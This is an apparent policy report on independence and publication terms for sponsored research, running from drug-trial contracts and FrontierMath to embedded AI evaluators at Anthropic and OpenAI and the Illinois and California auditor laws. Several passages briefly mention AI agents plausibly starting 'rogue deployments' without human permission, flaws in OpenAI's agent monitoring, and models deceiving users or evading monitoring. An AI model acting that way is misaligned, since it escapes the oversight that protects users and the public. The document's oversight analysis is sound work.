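| Ending the study | The company may end the study only for a serious reason that it gives in writing. The researchers may publish what they have found. | The company may end the study at any time, and the researchers will then return all data. |
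| Naming the funder | Either side may disclose the funding, and the company's access to the data, at any time. | Neither side will disclose the funding without the other's consent. |

Data ownership matters most after the sponsor and the researchers have fallen out, because the owner can stop the other side from using the data. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, the sponsor owned the data in 19, and the documents left ownership unclear in the other 13.

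A sponsor that works with several teams can also show each team only its own results. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* records that Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, called this a "divide and conquer" strategy. If the AI company split the thousand conversations among five teams, and the model deceived users in 0.5% of conversations, each team would have a 37% chance of seeing no deception in its 200 conversations. A team with the whole set would have less than a 1% chance of seeing none.

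Whoever analyses the data decides how to classify ambiguous cases. In some antidepressant trials, companies coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", according to *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*. The study examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet in 2008 and 2009. In 40 of them, the sponsor or a firm it had hired analysed the data without the academic authors. The academic authors did an independent analysis in only two. An AI company could similarly count deceptive answers as formatting errors. But the researchers might also misread the company's logs, so a fair contract lets the company publish its own analysis.

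A short review is reasonable because the company may notice a factual mistake or a description of an unfixed security flaw, but repeated reviews can delay publication indefinitely. If the company gets 60 days to read every new draft, three drafts can take 180 days, and by then it may have replaced the model. In a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists from around the time of the Toronto dispute, 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months, and 28% of those (about 6% of the whole group) had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. The 6% includes both delays that researchers chose and delays that sponsors imposed.

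A company's right to remove confidential information becomes a veto over publication if the contract counts the study's results as confidential. The contract should list what the company can remove and let a neutral third party settle disputes. METR's publication terms with Anthropic, for example, limit what Anthropic can redact. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) accepts that a pending patent application may justify a delay, but not permanent secrecy, and rejects general references to confidentiality as a reason for restricting publication.

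A sponsor can block publication without an outright ban if the contract makes its comments binding. In 13 of the 42 Danish trials, the researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments, so a sponsor could in principle have kept asking for changes. Research groups can adopt policies against such terms. In its *Statement of Independence*, for example, a research centre at Tufts Medical Center reserves "sole discretion over the decision to publish findings".

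A sponsor that can end a study may not need a veto over publication. In 23 of the Danish trials, the company could stop the trial for any reason. This power is more dangerous when the company can see results as they come in. Sponsors could do so in 40 of the 69 Lancet trials, and in 24 of those they could also stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or without any constraints. The AI company could end the deception study after the first week of bad results, or stop after 200 conversations with no deception and announce a pass. A German guideline, *Guidelines and recommendations for ensuring Good Epidemiological Practice (GEP)*, recommends agreements that prevent sponsors from ending a project early without "serious objective reasons". An AI company might have such a reason if the test leaked customers' data, but the researchers should still be able to publish what they had already found.

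Medical journals usually require authors to name their funders, so a secrecy clause about funding is hard to comply with once a trial is published. Many AI researchers post their work online without going through a journal, so the contract may be the only thing that determines when readers learn who funded the work.

### The journal editors' rule

Researchers who need a grant are in a weak position to negotiate, but drug companies need journals, because a favourable article in a respected journal helps to sell a drug. In 2001 members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) used this leverage, saying in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* that they would not review or publish studies whose conditions allowed the sponsor "to have sole control of the data or to withhold publication". They accepted that a sponsor could review a manuscript for a defined period,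 such as 30 to 60 days. Many planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming access to the data and control over the decision to publish. The editors also warned that government agencies might suppress findings that contradicted current policy.

At the time, few contracts met this standard. Schulman, Seils and colleagues (2002), in *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements*, asked 108 American medical schools about their agreements with companies, starting the month after the editors published their rule. According to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers' Independence* (2002), the median school guaranteed authors access to all the data from a multi-hospital trial in only 1% of its agreements, compared with 50% for schools that coordinated such trials. The median share of agreements that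 dealt with editorial control was 40%, and the share that guaranteed publication was under 1%. The survey came too soon to measure the rule's effect, but it provides a baseline.

Studies of trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to ethics committees, cover a longer period. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared Danish trials from before and after the rule, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues later repeated the comparison. Kasenda and colleagues studied Swiss, German and Canadian trials from around the time of the rule.

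| When committees approved the trials | Company-sponsored trials examined | Trials with constraints on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1995 | 44 in Denmark | 91% |
| 2000–2003 | 417 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada | 92% |
| 2004 | 44 in Denmark | 93% |
| 2012–2013 | 32 in Denmark | 91% |

The 417 trials include only those whose protocols described a publication agreement. Another 130 industry-sponsored protocols in the same sample did not mention one. If none of those trials had constraints, the figure would fall to 70%.

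Constraints were therefore about as common ten years after the rule as before it. But the table can't show whether they became milder, because it counts a 30-day right to comment, which the editors allowed, the same way as a veto. Kasenda and colleagues tried to separate the two but gave up because the protocols were too ambiguous. The Danish figures give some idea of the severe cases. Companies could have prevented publication in half the trials in 1994–1995. In 2012–2013, they could delay publication in half and demand binding changes in 31%. The comparison is rough because the second sample includes ten trials that companies only partly sponsored.

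American universities appear stricter in a 2005 survey by Mello and colleagues. About 85% of the 107 medical schools surveyed said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The protocol studies don't directly contradict this, since they come from other countries and include mere rights of review. But the protocols record terms that companies and researchers actually used, while the survey recorded what university offices said they would accept. In a later survey of clinical researchers, a relatively large share of those who ran trials would accept terms giving sponsors considerable control over publication. A university therefore protects its staff better by setting the terms itself than by leaving each researcher to negotiate.

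The editors also had trouble enforcing their rule. The Lancet had required authors to submit protocols since 2002, yet sponsors had influence over publication in 64 of the 69 industry trials it published in 2008 and 2009. Usually this was because company employees were co-authors, but in three trials the sponsor had to approve the manuscript. Ten protocols referred to separate agreements about the data or publication, none of which The Lancet had received. The journal could have asked for the contracts, but journals earn money from selling reprints of industry trials, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Journal of the American Medical Association began requiring independent statistical analysis and then published fewer industry-sponsored trials.

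Readers can't rely on articles to reveal publication terms. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 published trial articles with the agreements in their protocols, and 197 of the articles did not mention the publication agreement. In 25 articles, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials described restrictions.

Gøtzsche, a long-standing critic of the drug industry, was a co-author of the Lancet study and both studies of Danish trials. Kasenda's larger team found much the same pattern without him, so his views probably don't explain the results. None of these studies shows how often companies used their powers. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the researchers whether a sponsor had delayed or blocked their articles.

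### Coca-Cola's research agreements

Research contracts are rarely public, but journalists, campaigners and academics can sometimes obtain them from public universities. For *Always read the small print* (2019), Steele, Ruskin and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to collect 87,013 pages of records. Among them were five research agreements that Coca-Cola had signed with American and Canadian public institutions. The agreements gave the company the right to review research before publication, as well as control over study data, the disclosure of results and the acknowledgement of its funding.

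Members of the team explained in The Conversation that Coca-Cola did not control the day-to-day research. But it could end a study early without giving a reason and keep the rights to the data. Some agreements also gave it the final decision on any article until it had approved the researchers' final report. Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that the company had used this power to block unfavourable research. They also found that researchers could get restrictive clauses removed through negotiation, which suggests that some of these terms were only Coca-Cola's opening offer.

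The company told The BMJ (2019) that it expected research listed on its transparency website to follow its public principles, which give it no right to prevent publication and do not make funding depend on results. Public principles protect researchers less than a contract does, because a researcher in a dispute would have to rely on what both sides signed.

Five agreements can't represent all of Coca-Cola's research funding, and Ruskin runs US Right to Know, a group that campaigns against food companies' influence. The lack of evidence of suppression is also hard to interpret, because public records would not reveal self-censorship.

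Coca-Cola also paid for a large international study of childhood obesity. The researchers wrote in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* that the company required the study to be global but had no role in its conduct, analysis or publication. They sent quarterly reports on practical progress, published their methods and appointed an outside board to assess the sponsor's role. These precautions are sensible, but readers could more easily check whether the company had a role if they could see the contract. Steele and colleagues therefore recommend that journals make authors attach their funding agreements.

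### The FrontierMath contract

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them, but Epoch AI did not name the company when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI said that o3, its newest model, had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. A few hours before the o3 presentation, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

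Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the main terms. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, a right that Dong had lacked. But OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, and Epoch AI needed its written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 presentation, so OpenAI's role stayed secret for about six weeks while the benchmark attracted its first attention.

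Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. They had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder. The dispute became public through a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

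Epoch AI later gave a slightly different account, saying the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company had sponsored the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but not the existence of a sponsor. In that case, part of the secrecy was Epoch AI's own mistake.

The contributors also worried about what OpenAI might do with the problems. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Critics on LessWrong wanted this in writing, though one contributor doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether the company kept it. A ban on training also wouldn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model on the problems and continuing to develop the ones that score best. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of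 o3 in any way.

As a remedy, Epoch AI chose to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 of the commissioned problems, but this set was not yet ready in January 2025. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that the group could not vouch for it until it finished its own test. A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will usually fall between about 13% and 37%, so a score of 5% would have cast serious doubt on OpenAI's result but 18% would not.

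Epoch AI promised to tell contributors to future projects about company funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It repeats the disclosure commitment on its funders page, which lists two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. The page also lists funding from organizations that don't build AI models, such as a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to improve the benchmark. Epoch AI may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off the page.

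The promise covers only disclosure, so a company could still own the questions Epoch AI uses to test its models. Epoch AI could reduce this risk by keeping ownership and giving sponsors only sample problems. It would probably earn less from such a contract, because OpenAI was paying partly for a test it could run itself.

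## Agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI covered a single set of test problems. Evaluators who work inside an AI company may see unreleased models, internal messages and training methods, so the company usually wants more control over what the evaluators publish. METR has made many of its terms public, so readers can follow how they have changed.

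### METR's early pilots

METR did its first evaluations for AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation would have needed. Some people still came to believe that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, writing that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Any larger role would depend partly on whether governments required companies to give access and whether the companies wanted to work with METR.

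A confidential evaluation can reassure people even if they learn nothing from it. If a company announces that METR has tested its model, but METR can't describe the test, many readers will assume the model passed.

METR later published more of its work, but some companies required it to submit evaluation reports for their review and approval. These companies could block a report or ask for changes before approving it.

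In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR (2025) saw unredacted sample data and an unredacted draft of an internal Anthropic review. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its assessment most depended, but could not publish the answers. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again read an unredacted version, and this time it included a synopsis of the redactions, which helps readers judge how much the public version leaves out.

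### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report that METR then wrote. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

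METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says at the start that, except where noted, no company redacted information important to METR's conclusions. METR judged what was important and calls that judgement subjective. The companies also redacted some interesting supporting details that METR did not mention individually.

A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies join and three of them have a serious problem. If two of those three leave, the public report covers four companies, only one of which has a problem. Readers would think that a quarter of the companies had a serious problem, when the true share was half, and they would have no reason to doubt the figure because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

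METR openly acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the option to leave silently and how often it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is rare direct evidence of anticipatory self-censorship, though the case is mild. Any careful author drops weak and irrelevant claims. Doing so biases a report only if the author keeps equally weak claims that flatter the company, and METR does not say whether it kept such claims. Avoiding comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers, since a company has a much stronger reason to improve if the public knows that its rivals are safer.

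### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 on two projects with different terms. The better known was their six-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

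The other project was a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from July 21 to August 11. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. They gave OpenAI their full 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

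Evaluators have a good security reason to publish a summary, because details of a weakness could help someone exploit it. That doesn't justify concealing the redaction itself, since an evaluator can say it removed two pages about an unfixed flaw without describing the flaw. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said that Anthropic's position had softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that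 evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

On October 15 Anthropic published terms that turned this distinction into a system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

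| Tier | Access | Permission to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needed | Anthropic can withhold approval of the report |
| Second | More information | Not needed | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can publicly challenge them |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Not needed | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Its six embedded staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic may share the architecture after an internal review if the risk justifies it. Anthropic is especially careful with architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

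The limits on what METR can see are separate from the limits on what it can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information.

Suppose the imagined group finds that a Claude model deceives its users in 3% of conversations. In the first tier, Anthropic could stop the group from publishing. In the second or third, the group could publish the finding, though it might have to remove a passage about how Anthropic trained the model. If that passage explained the deception, the group could tell readers that an important part of the explanation was missing.

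METR has the right to object to a redaction, but no third party decides whether the redaction was justified. An objection could embarrass Anthropic, which still doesn't have to restore the text. A neutral arbitrator with access to the full report would protect the evaluator better.

Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is a reasonable precaution, because a company can't undo a leak. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators get more freedom, so an evaluator that wants it has a reason to avoid a damaging finding in its first report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for granting more freedom and promising a decision by a fixed date.

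Under Anthropic's own definition, independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Even METR doesn't clearly meet this definition. It takes no payment, but losing its free access to Anthropic's models would disrupt its work.

METR's security rules also limit internal review of its research. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to Clubic, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. These restrictions should reduce leaks, but they also leave fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake or notice that a conclusion has become softer between drafts.

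### SecureBio's principles

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, has published rules that would protect its findings well if companies accepted all of them. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal but have "no authority" to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio promises to say whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

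SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money from them. It discloses which arrangement applies and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also keeps some of its test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. If a company had trained a model on the questions it had seen, the model would probably score suspiciously higher on those than on the private ones.

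These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over analysis, transparency about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio applies it by asking for versions of models without safety filters, because users sometimes get around the filters. If its access was inadequate, it says so in the report.

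At Anthropic, however, SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. SecureBio's principles give it control over what a public report says but don't guarantee that one will be published. Anthropic has allowed SecureBio to publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

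In biology, evaluators may also have their own reasons to withhold results. SecureBio withholds results that could help someone make a weapon, after checking them against a list of dangerous topics or consulting outside experts. If a passage is missing from one of its reports, either SecureBio or the company may have removed it, and readers need to know which.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it did not want to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside them.

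Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace.

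OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse something important without an explanation.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter is much broader than a short list of agreed categories. Evaluators are embedded to learn non-public information, so it covers nearly everything they learn. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

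The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that a released model deceived users in 1% of conversations and an internal one did so in 20%, it could publish only the first figure. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee is further from OpenAI's managers than anyone else in the process. But OpenAI shares make up most of the foundation's wealth, so the committee is a poor substitute for publication.

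Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Apollo insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help OpenAI analyse and debug models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its discoveries. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. If it later judged a model that it had helped to fix, it would be judging its own work.

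Critics focused on how much OpenAI still controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information from it for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms concern published terms.

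In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to start without being forced to, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks they may still satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The best argument for OpenAI is that the agreements are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

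### Paying Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Each company's average of at least $200 million a year would be about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

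Clubic questions how Anthropic can require evaluators to be financially independent while paying Accenture directly. The answer depends on whether the requirement applies to Accenture as a whole or to its subsidiary Faculty. Accenture could probably survive without Anthropic's money, but Faculty is much smaller, and its managers could lose a large part of their work if Anthropic left. The people who write the report may therefore face pressure that Accenture doesn't.

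Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. A report that a leading model was unsafe could make those clients hesitate, which would give Accenture a reason to be lenient even if someone else paid for the evaluation. A pooled fund would therefore remove only one of the two conflicts. Separating Faculty's evaluators from Accenture's sales staff and basing the evaluators' pay on accuracy would help reduce the other.

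Evaluators also worry about losing access. In September they published an open letter of minimum conditions, in which they asked for independent control of findings, broad access to companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

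### Recommended terms

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. A schedule gives evaluators protection that a general right to publish doesn't. If a report is due in March and doesn't appear, readers can ask why. A company also finds it harder to treat a critical report as hostile if the evaluator was due to publish that month anyway.

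Each report would explain what the evaluators examined, their evidence and uncertainties, and which of their earlier recommendations the company had not followed. The company would see it first but could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. It would publish its plan for dealing with the recommendations and make a senior employee accountable for its response. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

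| | Charnock and colleagues | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with some categories excluded | Selected models and tests, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Evaluator has editorial control | No company veto | Evaluator has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
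| Redactions | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Telling readers | State whether redactions matter to the conclusions | Can publicly dispute a redaction | Can say if restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Evaluators' freedom has to be compatible with protecting companies' legitimate secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could vet evaluators, supervise them on site, limit what they take away and impose cooling-off periods before they work elsewhere. Reuters reported that companies had also discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

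Cooling-off periods could be hard to staff because there are so few evaluators. Suppose four companies each host six evaluators, and everyone who spends a year at one company must wait six months before going to another. Each person would be available only two-thirds of the time, so the companies would need 36 evaluators instead of 24. People who can't move between companies are also less able to compare them, and METR already avoided such comparisons in the Frontier Risk Report.

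### Whether unfavourable findings come out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports are the best available evidence, because readers can compare METR's conclusions with the company's. The first concerned Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the report's major claims, including whether it gave adequate evidence for them. METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

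METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and explained the differences, so readers can see whether its assessment changed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the revisions materially affected METR's opinions.

METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

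METR could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the reviews, reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which outsiders could not have known without METR's access.

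On the same day, November 5, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

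Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided any particular redaction.

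For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators' project, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction right it agreed with METR in October. The assessment was also a fairly easy test of Anthropic's tolerance of outside scrutiny, because Amodei had already warned that AI was accelerating AI research and some investors may have liked hearing that Anthropic was moving faster. The review of the August risk report is stronger evidence of that tolerance because it challenged claims Anthropic had made about itself.

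These cases show that METR can publish criticism of Anthropic. They show much less about evaluators who need the company's permission to publish, or who have less money and a weaker reputation than METR. They also leave out any report that a company blocked, since outsiders would not normally know about it. Transluce has made a blocked report easier to notice by publishing its terms and dates before starting work, so readers will know that a report on OpenAI was due if none appears.

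## Legal independence requirements for AI auditors

METR and Transluce had to negotiate their terms with AI companies, which could have refused them access. Legislators have started to set some of these terms. In 2026, Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on third parties that evaluate AI companies, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

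Illinois has the strictest of the state laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year from January 2028. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar safety laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the compulsory audit among the features that only Illinois has.

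The Illinois law defines independence mainly in financial terms. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and its report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

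The law doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would presumably count, so Epoch AI might be unable to audit a company whose stock it holds in its diversified portfolio. A foundation's stake in Anthropic would probably not disqualify a group it funds, because the foundation isn't the auditor. If a researcher on the audit team owns shares, the law clearly requires disclosure but doesn't clearly require the auditor to remove that person. The law also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, what other services the auditor can sell that client, or how many years it can audit the same company.

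The company has less power over publication than Anthropic has with its first-tier evaluators. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, though the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may not see what the company removed.

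The audit checks whether the company complies with the law, which mostly means writing a safety framework and following it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but doesn't specify how strict it must be. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that evades monitoring in up to 5% of tests, and the auditor finds that the model does so in 3%. The auditor could honestly report that the company followed its framework, even if most experts thought 3% was dangerous.

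A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict of interest or signs a careless report, though other laws might apply.

### California's rules for auditors

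California regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to hire them. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) is one of two such laws the governor approved on September 9, 2026. Starting in January 2029, it requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before they offer or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor can't audit a company with which it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. The auditor also can't judge its own work, which would probably stop Goodfire from auditing the parts of OpenAI's models that it helps debug.

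The law also restricts moves between auditors and AI companies. An auditor can't assign someone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff can't seek or accept a job at the company while they take part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this, so staff can start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends. The ban on negotiating during the audit helps, but staff may still favour the company in the hope of a later offer.

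Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If any other auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and can refer it to the attorney general. Removal could end a small evaluator's business in California. Illinois's penalties fall on the AI company, so the two states' rules would work better together. The California law only requires auditors to give their report to the company they audited, so the public may never see it.

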